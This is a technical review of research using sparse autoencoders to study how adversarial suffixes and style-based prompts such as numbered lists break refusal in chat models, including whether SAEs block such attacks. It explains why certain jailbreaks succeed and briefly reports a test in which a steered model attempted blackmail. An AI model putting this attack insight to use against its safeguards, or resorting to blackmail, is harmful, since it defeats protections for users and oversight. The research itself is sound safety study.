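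$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - h' \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0.2 means the SAE leaves a fifth of the activations' variance unexplained. If a suffix makes activations on different requests more similar, their variance (the denominator) falls, and the FVU can rise even though the SAE's absolute error is unchanged. Using the same denominator with and without the suffix avoids this.

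### A worked example

Suppose a researcher gives a model one harmful request about poisons and reads five dictionary features at the last template token. The researcher compares two suffixes from the same search with a random string of the same length. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature or measure | No suffix | Random string | Failed suffix | Successful suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic substances | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
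| Declining a request | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Opening of a how-to answer | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Garbled text | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Code symbols | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| L0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Reconstruction error (FVU) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Comparing the random string with no suffix isolates the effect of gibberish. The garbled-text feature appears and the reconstruction error rises by 0.10, but the model still refuses. Comparing the failed suffix with the random string isolates the effect of optimisation. The code-symbols feature appears, the how-to feature begins to fire, and the refusal feature falls by 1.5. Comparing the successful suffix with the failed one isolates what changes when the attack succeeds. The refusal feature falls from 6.0 to 2.0 and the how-to feature rises from 1.0 to 5.0, while L0 stays the same and the reconstruction error barely changes.

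The features for garbled text and code symbols don't distinguish the successful suffix from the failed one. Someone who compared the successful suffix only with the bare request would miss this, see large shifts in both features, and might use them to explain the attack's success. The attack might still need these features along with something the failed suffix lacks. Switching them off in the successful case would show whether the attack needs them.

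The failed and successful suffixes both activate all five features, so their Jaccard overlap is 1 if every active feature counts, but only 0.5 if just each suffix's three strongest features count. The refusal feature has lost two thirds of its strength, which neither value measures.

Experiments need many requests because some are easier to jailbreak than others. If the successes come mostly from mild requests, a drop in harm features may reflect the requests rather than the suffix. Comparing successes and failures on the same request removes this problem. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested 30 harmful requests, each with six kinds of suffix, including random strings, an irrelevant passage of natural text and formatting instructions. The irrelevant passage shows the effect of putting any text between the request and the reply. They also distinguished GCG attacks that failed outright from those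 where the model first agreed and then refused, which helps separate the agreeing opening from the harmful answer.

A random string is not a useful control for a jailbreak written in ordinary language. For such jailbreaks, Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each disguised request to make it plainly harmful again. They kept only the pairs where the model under study refused the rewritten version, and analysed successful and failed jailbreaks separately.

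Testing every feature in a large dictionary also produces false positives. If a researcher tests 16,000 features at a 1% significance level, about 160 will appear to change even when the attack affects none of them. Researchers usually address this by selecting features on one set of prompts and testing them on another.

### Why an SAE always finds familiar features

An SAE learns its features from ordinary text, so it can represent a suffix's effect on the model only in terms of those features. If a study reports that every feature active under an attack also occurs in normal writing, that result is not evidence about the attack, because the method could not have produced any other.

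Suppose a suffix pushes the activation one unit along a direction that ordinary text never uses, and ten mutually perpendicular dictionary directions each overlap this new direction by 0.3. The best approximation from those ten has a squared length of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, which leaves a squared error of only 0.1. If an SAE's encoder produced this approximation, almost all of the new direction would appear as ten familiar features, each at a strength of 0.3. If only one dictionary direction overlapped it, also by 0.3, the squared error would be 0.91.

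Something new can therefore appear only as reconstruction error or as familiar features in unusual combinations or at unusual strengths. Both signals need a baseline, because reconstruction error rises on any unusual text and odd combinations are common. If each feature fires independently on 1% of tokens, a particular set of three will fire together about once in a million tokens. But a token with 100 active features contains 161,700 sets of three, so even ordinary sentences will contain some that a researcher has never seen.

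*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this ambiguity. The researchers tried to rebuild the refusal direction of a chat model, Gemma-2-2B, from the features of an SAE trained on its base model. The base model hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse, and it doesn't refuse in the way the chat model does. With 64 features, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the real one and left 74% of it unexplained. But removing the rebuilt direction from the chat model cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real one. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusal about half the time.

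Galichin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training for refusal repurposes features the base model already had. The interventions show that a combination of the base model's features can control refusal. The unexplained 74% could come from base model features outside the 64 or from something that later training created, and we can't tell which from the base model's dictionary alone.

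To show that jailbreaks reuse the features a model uses on ordinary requests, researchers need a test that could give a negative result. They can check whether the features that separate successful from failed suffixes also separate ordinary requests that the model answers from those it refuses. A stronger test is to steer the model with those features on a request that has no suffix. Researchers can also run the attack on the SAE's reconstruction alone, as Stevinson and colleagues did with images.

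### SAEs trained on base models

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers studying chat models often reuse one trained on the base model. Yeo and colleagues did this for both of their models, and Saiyed and colleagues for the Gemma models. This is sound only if the SAE still fits the model after chat training.

Borrowed SAEs reconstruct activations fairly well. Galichin and colleagues tested them on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Moving from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed little loss, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the models' original training data.

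Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model are less stable in the chat version. Galichin and colleagues ran the same text through each base model and its chat version, and selected the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, roughly 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. A label drawn from the base model's strongest activations may therefore describe when the feature fires in the base model but not in the chat model. These tests used ordinary text and conversations, so they do not show how well a base-model SAE fits a chat model processing an optimised adversarial suffix. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features they selected were hard to interpret, and recommend training SAEs on chat models directly.

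### Information that SAEs lose

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts that include jailbreaks. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that is trained on labelled examples and takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. They used the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and held back some types of jailbreak for the final test.

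The linear probe scored over 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction to find out whether the information was missing or spread across many features. These probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the raw activations when the jailbreaks were unfamiliar, and about 0.002 lower when they were familiar. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information about harm that was still present in the model. If harm features activate less under an attack, the cause may be the SAE rather than the model, and a linear probe at the same position can help distinguish the two. The loss may be small for optimised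 suffixes, though, since the only GCG suffix in the experiment was among the familiar jailbreaks, where the difference was negligible.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research, but they do not consider SAEs useless. They found through an SAE feature for question marks that their harmless examples contained questions and their harmful ones did not, which would have distorted any comparison between the two sets. One reader commented that the task favoured the linear probe, which learns the researchers' exact definition of harmful intent from labels. The model's own concept may differ slightly, and an SAE could represent that concept correctly but score worse. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

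Yeo and colleagues trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then checked whether the probes would classify successful jailbreaks as harmless, in line with the model's own behaviour. A probe restricted to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features tied to refusal did so for 85% of the jailbreaks on Gemma-2-2B and 66% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52% and 3% for a probe on the full activation. This favours SAEs, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had already selected those features for their effect on refusal and made no similar selection for the other probe. Activation along the refusal direction would have been a fairer comparison.

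SAE readings can also change when the input changes only slightly, as Saiyed and colleagues note.

### Missing features and random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active often while others were active very rarely. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

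This is a serious limitation for research on attacks, because an optimised suffix might exploit features that ordinary text rarely activates, and the SAE is likely to have missed those features. However, the artificial data do not closely resemble real activations. The features were random and independent, and 3,200 of them were packed very densely into 100 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed fixed at random values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

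| Measure | Fully trained | Kept near random start | Fixed random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The SAE kept near its random initialization also scored 0.88 for the accuracy of its feature labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

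The near-random version can still learn a lot, because a direction can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fixed random directions are a cleaner control, and they did clearly worse on two of the three measures in the table. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

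The fixed version could also serve as a control in jailbreak studies. If successful suffixes share as many features in a random dictionary as in a trained one, the overlap may come from broad similarities between the activations they produce, and the trained features would add nothing to the explanation.

### Labels and effects

A correctly labelled feature may still have no influence on the behaviour being studied. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seemed to represent "green". Both fired when the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, and both promoted green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature turned out to represent green as a numerical colour code, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the researchers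 asked for the code.

The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the passages that most activated each feature, which is the evidence researchers normally use to label features. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later features each one influenced and the output words each one favoured.

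The note presents these results as preliminary. The test was deliberately hard because the features in each group looked alike, and it used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. But research on refusal faces the same difficulty, because a feature that fires on apologies and warnings might make the model refuse or might only respond to text about refusal. The researchers found a similar split among features related to desperation. Strengthening one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while strengthening others that looked much the same did not. A drop in a "refusal" feature under attack is therefore only a possible explanation for the jailbreak until someone restores the feature and the model refuses again.

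## Whether attacks share features with one another and with ordinary text

If suffixes found on different models activate the same features, the models may share a weakness. If ordinary text also activates those features, the weakness is part of how the models normally work. In April 2026, Saiyed and colleagues compared suffixes with one another, then tested whether attacks still work when a model must run on an SAE's reconstruction of its activations. Zhao, Li and colleagues (*Unleashing the Unseen*, 2026) started from ordinary text and tested whether harmless features can act as jailbreaks.

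### Overlap between suffixes

Saiyed and colleagues used suffixes from GCG and from BEAST, which searches using the model's output probabilities instead of gradients. They ran suffixes from several source models through Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B separately. For each of these three models, they listed the SAE features that each suffix activated most strongly and computed the Jaccard overlap between each pair of lists.

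Two suffixes had an average overlap of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.16. A suffix and a random string had an average overlap of 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If two sets of $n$ features have $s$ in common, then $J = s/(2n-s)$, and the shared fraction is

$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

An adversarial suffix shared about 53% of its top features with another adversarial suffix and about 17% with a random string. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why suffixes transfer between models.

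Their appendix also gives the overlap between one random string and another, which weakens the conclusion considerably.

| Search | Model and SAE | Two suffixes | Two random strings | Suffix and random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| GCG | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| GCG | Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BEAST | Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
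| BEAST | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| BEAST | Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Two random strings shared about half of their top features on average (an overlap of 0.33), even though nobody had optimised them. Suffixes resembled one another more than random strings did only on Llama. On the other two models, the SAE separated suffixes from random strings, but the two groups were about equally uniform.

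In Saiyed and colleagues' published code, the random strings came in five categories: alphanumeric, mixed-case, lowercase, numeric and Unicode characters. A GCG suffix consists of tokens from the model's vocabulary, many of them words or pieces of words, so it would activate different features from a string of digits even if it had no effect on refusal. The categories may also inflate the baseline of 0.33, because two strings of digits resemble each other. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, or the tokens of a successful suffix in shuffled order, would be a fairer control.

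None of these strings is natural text, so the experiment can't show whether natural text activates the same features. A suffix that shares 17% of its top features with random characters could share 60% with a request for a numbered list, or only 5%. Finding out would require running ordinary requests through the same SAE, including ones the model answers and ones it refuses.

Saiyed and colleagues had to use one dictionary at a time because feature numbers in Gemma's SAE don't correspond to those in Llama's. The overlap therefore describes how one model processes suffixes from several sources, and doesn't show that several models process them through equivalent features. The researchers report more overlap between suffixes from the same model family than from different families, but models in a family usually share a vocabulary, so their suffixes may just share tokens.

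The figures also depend on which dictionary the researchers used. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features when they differed only in random seed. A low overlap can also be misleading. Li et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could alter its SAE features without much effect on the model's own activations.

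Suffixes also transferred poorly between models, which leaves little transfer for shared features to explain. In Saiyed and colleagues' tests, suffixes moved from one model to another had a median success rate of 8.75%, while the same harmful requests with no suffix succeeded between 13.8% and 52.8% of the time, depending on the model. If they scored both the same way, a typical transferred suffix made a model less likely to answer than no suffix did.

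### Running the model on an SAE's reconstruction

To test whether an attack causally depends on the features it activates, which overlap can't show, Saiyed and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. They changed no weights and did not add the reconstruction error back, so the later layers received only what the SAE's features could reconstruct.

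The experiments used six models and 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each model received the requests alone, with suffixes tuned on its plain version ("transferred" in the table), and with suffixes tuned on its version containing the SAE ("re-optimised").

| Model | Plain model, request alone | Plain model, GCG suffix | With SAE, request alone | With SAE, transferred suffix | With SAE, re-optimised suffix |
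|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

Saiyed and colleagues report that GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% on the plain models to 19.05% for re-optimised suffixes. The medians calculated from the individual results are 53.2% and 20.0%, close enough not to affect the argument.

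Inserting the SAE also reduced the success of bare requests on five of the six models, so much of the fall in attack success is unrelated to the suffixes. Averaged over all six models, the success rate fell from 30.9% to 16.0% for bare requests and from 59.4% to 23.2% for requests with GCG suffixes. The suffixes therefore added 28.5 percentage points on the plain models and 7.2 points with the SAEs. That 21.3-point drop is still large, but it is smaller than the 36.2-point fall in the overall success rate with suffixes.

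Inserting an SAE lowered the median success rate of BEAST from 19.35% to 9.7%, which Saiyed and colleagues take as a sign that the protection extends to attacks that don't use gradients. However, on models without an SAE, BEAST suffixes succeeded less often than bare requests, at 20.4% against 30.9% on average. Inserting an SAE cut both rates by roughly half. The BEAST results are therefore weak evidence about how an SAE interferes with an attack, because the attack hardly worked even without an SAE.

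Results on Gemma-2-9B give the clearest evidence that dictionary features can transmit an attack's effect. With the SAE in place, re-optimised suffixes raised success from 1.8% to 38.1%, and that effect had to pass through the dictionary. But the same suffixes barely raised success on the plain model, from 29.6% for the bare request to 31.2%. They seem to have exploited something about the altered model, perhaps the SAE's distortions.

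On both Llama models with SAEs, by contrast, re-optimised suffixes did worse than the bare request, so the search had found nothing useful. In a smaller test with 50 requests, though, suffixes from a longer search on the SAE version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on the plain version 64% of the time, compared with 24% for those from the standard search. The suffixes from the longer search must have relied on something that both versions respond to. This is some evidence for reuse, although the plain model might also respond to parts of the activation that the SAE would have removed.

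### Sparsity and depth

Saiyed and colleagues then compared the five SAEs with L0s from 11 to 310 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Without an SAE, the suffixes tuned on this model succeeded 77.3% of the time.

| Suffixes | L0 of 11 | L0 of 36 | L0 of 68 | L0 of 138 | L0 of 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on plain model, tested with SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
| Tuned with SAE, tested on plain model | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

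Transferred suffixes worked more often when the SAE kept more features, but an SAE with 310 active features still blocked most of the attacks. In the same experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the trend was weaker, with transferred suffixes working 0.5% of the time with 32 or 64 active features and 2.3% with 128 or 256.

Depth had a larger effect. In Gemma-2-9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 3.7% at layer 10, 13.9% at layer 20, 8.1% at layer 30 and 51.4% at layer 35. In Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 0.0% at layer 7 to 32.4% at layer 19 and 59.6% at layer 23. Without an SAE it was 58.8%, so the SAE gave no protection at layer 23. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate stayed below 1% up to layer 19, then rose to 7.3% at layer 23.

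One explanation is that the early layers have not yet turned the suffix into anything the SAE's dictionary represents well. By the later layers, the suffix may have produced a familiar pattern, such as the one that precedes an agreeing reply, which an SAE would reproduce as it would any other. This would be consistent with attacks reusing ordinary features near the output. A simpler explanation is that an error introduced early has more layers in which to grow. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

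With the SAE at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, bare requests succeeded 12.2% of the time, while requests with transferred suffixes succeeded only 0.9% of the time. At layer 27 of Llama, the rates were 23.9% and 6.0%. Because the suffixes lowered success well below the rate for bare requests, the SAE must have done more than cancel their effect. The combination of suffix and SAE either made the model refuse more or left it unable to give a coherent harmful answer.

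Success rates for transferred suffixes on Llama-3.1-8B also vary widely between experiments, at 0.5%, 22.5% and 34%. Saiyed and colleagues obtained the first two with layer-19 SAEs from different developers, with about 131,000 and 65,000 dictionary features respectively. Sparsity is unlikely to explain the gap, since only 2.3% of attacks succeeded with the larger dictionary even when 256 features were active. The 34% comes from the test with 50 requests, which has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it does not clearly conflict with 22.5% if both experiments used the same SAE. But 0.5% and 22.5% differ by too much to be chance, so the protection evidently depends on the choice of SAE.

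### Why suffixes fail with an SAE in place

Saiyed and colleagues explain the protection as a bottleneck, in which forcing activations through a sparse dictionary leaves the attacker's search with fewer directions to exploit. This might explain why re-optimised suffixes do poorly, but it can't explain why transferred suffixes do, because the search for those had finished before the SAE was added. The trend with L0 comes entirely from transferred suffixes, so it isn't evidence that the search became harder.

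Saiyed and colleagues' analysis of the search itself gives limited support for the bottleneck. At each step, GCG's gradient is a matrix with one row for each suffix token. They measured how similar this matrix was from one step to the next and how many independent directions it effectively contained (its effective rank). They also measured the ratio of its largest singular value to its second largest, which is higher when a single direction dominates.

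| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, plain | Llama-3.1-8B, with SAE | Gemma-2-9B, plain | Gemma-2-9B, with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between successive gradients | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Effective rank | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Largest singular value over second largest | 24 | 28 | 8 | 8 |
| Loss | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

If the SAE concentrated the gradient in fewer directions, the effective rank should fall and the ratio should rise. Both changed slightly on Llama, and neither changed by a statistically significant amount on Gemma. There was little room for further concentration because a single direction already accounted for more than 97% of the gradient's variance in both plain models.

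The similarity between successive gradients rose sharply in both models. Saiyed and colleagues interpret this as stagnation, which is plausible, but the similarity may be a result of the search failing rather than the cause. A search that finds no better suffix keeps nearly the same one, so the gradient barely changes. The higher loss confirms that the search did worse, though part of the increase may come from the SAE making the model worse at predicting any text.

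The attack may instead depend on the part of the activation that the dictionary discards. A smaller L0 usually means a larger reconstruction error, so this explanation also predicts that sparser SAEs will block more transferred suffixes. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, so the discarded part is not just noise.

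Some of the information SAEs discard concerns refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the small chat model Qwen1.5-0.5B, compares an SAE trained on web text with one trained on conversations. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE did. The Gemma SAEs that Saiyed and colleagues inserted came from base models, so they may also represent refusal poorly. But losing part of the refusal signal should make bare requests succeed more often, and this happened only on Llama-3.1-8B.

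There is also evidence that SAE dictionaries capture part of what jailbreaks change. Assogba and colleagues selected SAE features according to how a jailbreak altered the model's representation of a request, then steered the model with those features while leaving the reconstruction error untouched. The steering worked better than their baseline defences across four models and thirteen attacks, including attack types they had not used to select the features. This result doesn't prove that the attacks work through these features, because strengthening a refusal feature could block an attack that acts elsewhere.

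A simpler explanation is that optimised suffixes are fragile, and almost any disturbance of this size would break them. Saiyed and colleagues mention a defence that adds random noise to a model's input embeddings, which cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 94% to 0%. No SAE was involved. To test this explanation, researchers would compare the SAE with noise of equal size:

$$h_{\text{SAE}} = h - e, \qquad h_{\text{noise}} = h - \lVert e \rVert\, u$$

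Here $e$ is the reconstruction error on the token and $u$ is a random direction of length one. The dictionary would be irrelevant to the result if noise stopped as many attacks as the SAE, whereas the direction of the error would matter if noise stopped far fewer. Saiyed and colleagues did not run this control, so their results don't show whether an attack uses the discarded information or is merely easy to disrupt.

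The noise needs to be chosen carefully because its type can affect the result. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random perturbations of the same length did. They also describe later work in which the difference disappeared with another kind of random perturbation. A model may be insensitive to most directions, and noise spread evenly over all of them would then be too mild a comparison.

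Noise can also weaken refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering models in random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The control should therefore add noise to harmful requests without a suffix as well as to attacks, to measure how much the noise alone changes compliance.

Finally, the SAE may reduce harmful answers by making all answers worse. Saiyed and colleagues tested 1,500 jailbreak prompts from existing collections and judged the replies in three ways. A harmful-content classifier counted 23.2% of replies as successful attacks without an SAE and 16.0% with one. When every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, the rates were 96.0% and 96.9%. So the models refused no more often with the SAE, but fewer of their replies contained harmful content, as expected if the SAE damaged their answers.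 This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier's confidence intervals overlap and the third method showed a smaller drop, from 44.8% to 41.4%.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows how much inserting an SAE can damage a model's predictions. On conversations, the better of its two chat-model SAEs raised the prediction loss by 0.39, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about 68% of its original value. Saiyed and colleagues judged side effects by how often bare harmful requests succeeded. A test of general ability, such as answering harmless questions, would show how much of the protection comes at the expense of the model's usefulness.

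### Harmless styles that act as jailbreaks

Comparing suffixes with random strings leaves out ordinary text. In work first released in 2024, Zhao and colleagues looked for suffixes that made a model answer harmless questions in a particular style, then tested whether the same suffixes made it answer harmful ones. They chose two styles common in normal writing, poems and numbered points.

Some of the suffixes consisted of real tokens. Others were vectors that no typed text could produce, which Zhao and colleagues fed to the model in place of token embeddings. They tried each suffix on 500 harmless and 520 harmful requests, and GPT-4-turbo judged the replies. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

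| Model | Suffix | Harmless replies in the style | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Numbered points, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Poem, vectors | 96.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Numbered points, vectors | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Poem, vectors | 85.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Numbered points, vectors | 94.4% | 93.6% |
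| Mistral-7B | Poem, tokens | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Numbered points, tokens | 88.4% | 88.3% |

On the two Llama models, the suffixes for numbered points broke refusal but the suffixes for poems did not, although both reliably produced their style on harmless requests. The results on Mistral-7B are less informative because that model refuses less often even without a suffix. In Saiyed and colleagues' experiments, it answered nearly half of the harmful requests when no suffix was added.

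Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with harmless SAE features did about as much harm as steering in random directions, so breaking refusal with a harmless feature is not remarkable in itself. The poem suffixes on Llama had effects no larger than those of random directions. The rate of 67.8% or more for numbered points is far outside the random range, so numbered points must have some more specific connection to compliance.

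That connection may lie in how the reply begins. A model can write a refusal as a poem, but a reply that opens with "1. The first step" has already started to comply. A suffix that makes this opening likely would have the same effect as a GCG suffix that targets "Sure, here is". The jailbreak would then rely on a feature for beginning an answer, and the list format would matter only because it produces that opening. Researchers could check this by giving the model a list style whose first words still allow a refusal.

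Zhao and colleagues also obtained suffixes from pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, then tested their effect on harmless requests. One suffix made Llama 2 reply in bullet points 78.6% of the time and answer 77.8% of harmful requests. Two vector suffixes, each with a success rate of about 90%, produced replies styled like a BASIC program or full of repetition in more than half of the harmless cases.

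These examples show that a suffix found purely for its harmful effect can also induce a recognisable style, but they don't show how common this is. Zhao and colleagues identified the styles by reading the replies, and acknowledge that they couldn't identify one for some suffixes. Chat models also often use bullet points without any suffix, so the 78.6% needs to be compared with a baseline. The researchers suspect that the search led to bullet points because many of the harmful prompts involve step-by-step instructions.

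### Whether the request or the suffix dominates

To measure how much a suffix controls the model, Zhao and colleagues used the last hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts the first token of its reply. They recorded it for the request alone ($H_p$), the suffix alone ($H_s$) and the two together ($H_{p+s}$). They then computed the Pearson correlation between the combined state and each of the others, treating the coordinates of the two vectors as paired observations:

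$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the two vectors have the same pattern of high and low coordinates, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Zhao and colleagues say the suffix dominates if the combined state correlates more with $H_s$ than with $H_p$.

| Suffix | Correlation with request alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
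|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GCG suffixes | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem, vectors | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Numbered points, vectors | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BASIC program, vectors | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition, vectors | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The pattern matches the success rates on Llama 2. With the poem suffix, the model's state was nearly the same as with the harmful request alone, and the model still refused. The suffix for numbered points produced a similar state with the request and without any request. GCG suffixes also dominated the model's state, but less strongly than the two suffixes Zhao and colleagues obtained from harmful answers.

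Each correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors after subtracting each one's mean, so the two values are not shares of influence and needn't add up to 1. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, and 0.54 to about 57°. If both values come from the same request, $H_p$ and $H_s$ can be at most 75° apart, so their correlation with each other is at least 0.25. Part of the poem suffix's 0.54 could therefore reflect its similarity to the request rather than its influence. A few coordinates with very large values could also determine most of a correlation.

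A more serious problem is that the last hidden state mainly determines how the reply begins. A harmful request alone leads to a refusal. When a suffix succeeds, the reply begins differently, so the combined state must differ from $H_p$, the state for the request alone. If the suffix alone also prompts the model to begin a list, the combined state will resemble the suffix's own state, $H_s$. The correlations may therefore reflect only that the attack succeeded, without explaining how. Comparing successful and failed requests with the same suffix would show how much the correlations reveal beyond whether the attack succeeded.

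The measure also treats the state as a whole and identifies no features in it. The correlation with $H_s$ would be high if the suffix activated an ordinary feature for list-writing, and equally high if it exploited an accidental flaw with the same result on every request. The evidence that attacks reuse ordinary features comes from the styles themselves. Suffixes for numbered points show that the pull towards an ordinary format can be enough to defeat refusal in these models. Zhao and colleagues used only the correlation to test whether the GCG suffixes worked in the same way.

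The same contrast between styles did appear without any suffix, when several models were fine-tuned on 1,000 questions and answers written in one style, with anything harmful filtered out. Before this training, GPT-4o answered none of the harmful test requests. It answered 72.7% of them after training on numbered points, 4.9% after training on poems and 0.5% after training on a random selection of harmless conversations. For Llama 2, the figures after training were 80.4%, 14.2% and 20.2%.

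Ordinary text produced the effect, so the link between numbered points and compliance does not depend on the odd tokens of an optimised suffix. However, training changes a model's weights and a suffix does not, so the two could weaken refusal through different internal mechanisms. The way a reply begins could again be responsible. Training on the BASIC style raised GPT-4o's rate to 99.2%, and Zhao and colleagues' sample BASIC reply starts with "Here are three tips for staying healthy". GCG directly searches for suffixes that elicit this kind of agreeing restatement.

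## How far activations under attack depart from those on ordinary text

A suffix could work through familiar features and still leave a model in a state that ordinary text rarely produces. It might activate far more features than usual, or produce activations that an SAE reconstructs badly. L0 (the number of active features) and reconstruction error would show this, but no published study appears to report either for GCG suffixes. Saiyed and colleagues ran such suffixes through SAEs but compared only the strongest features for each suffix, between 59 and 135 depending on the model and the search. Because each list of features was cut off at a set length, it can't show whether a suffix activates more features than ordinary text does.

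The available evidence comes from related cases. Some researchers have measured activations on scrambled or misspelled text that isn't adversarial, others have compared GCG suffixes with near copies of them, and the largest study of jailbreaks used fluent prompts.

### Scrambled text

Even unoptimised gibberish can raise L0. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary text, ran it through Pythia-160m, a small language model, and examined the activations with SAEs trained on normal text. At layer 9, where the effect was largest, shuffled text activated 81 more features on average than the original. Shuffling the text in longer chunks, of up to 30 words, had a smaller effect. A GCG suffix is about as disordered as shuffled words, so it would probably raise L0 too, and that rise may have nothing to do with refusal.

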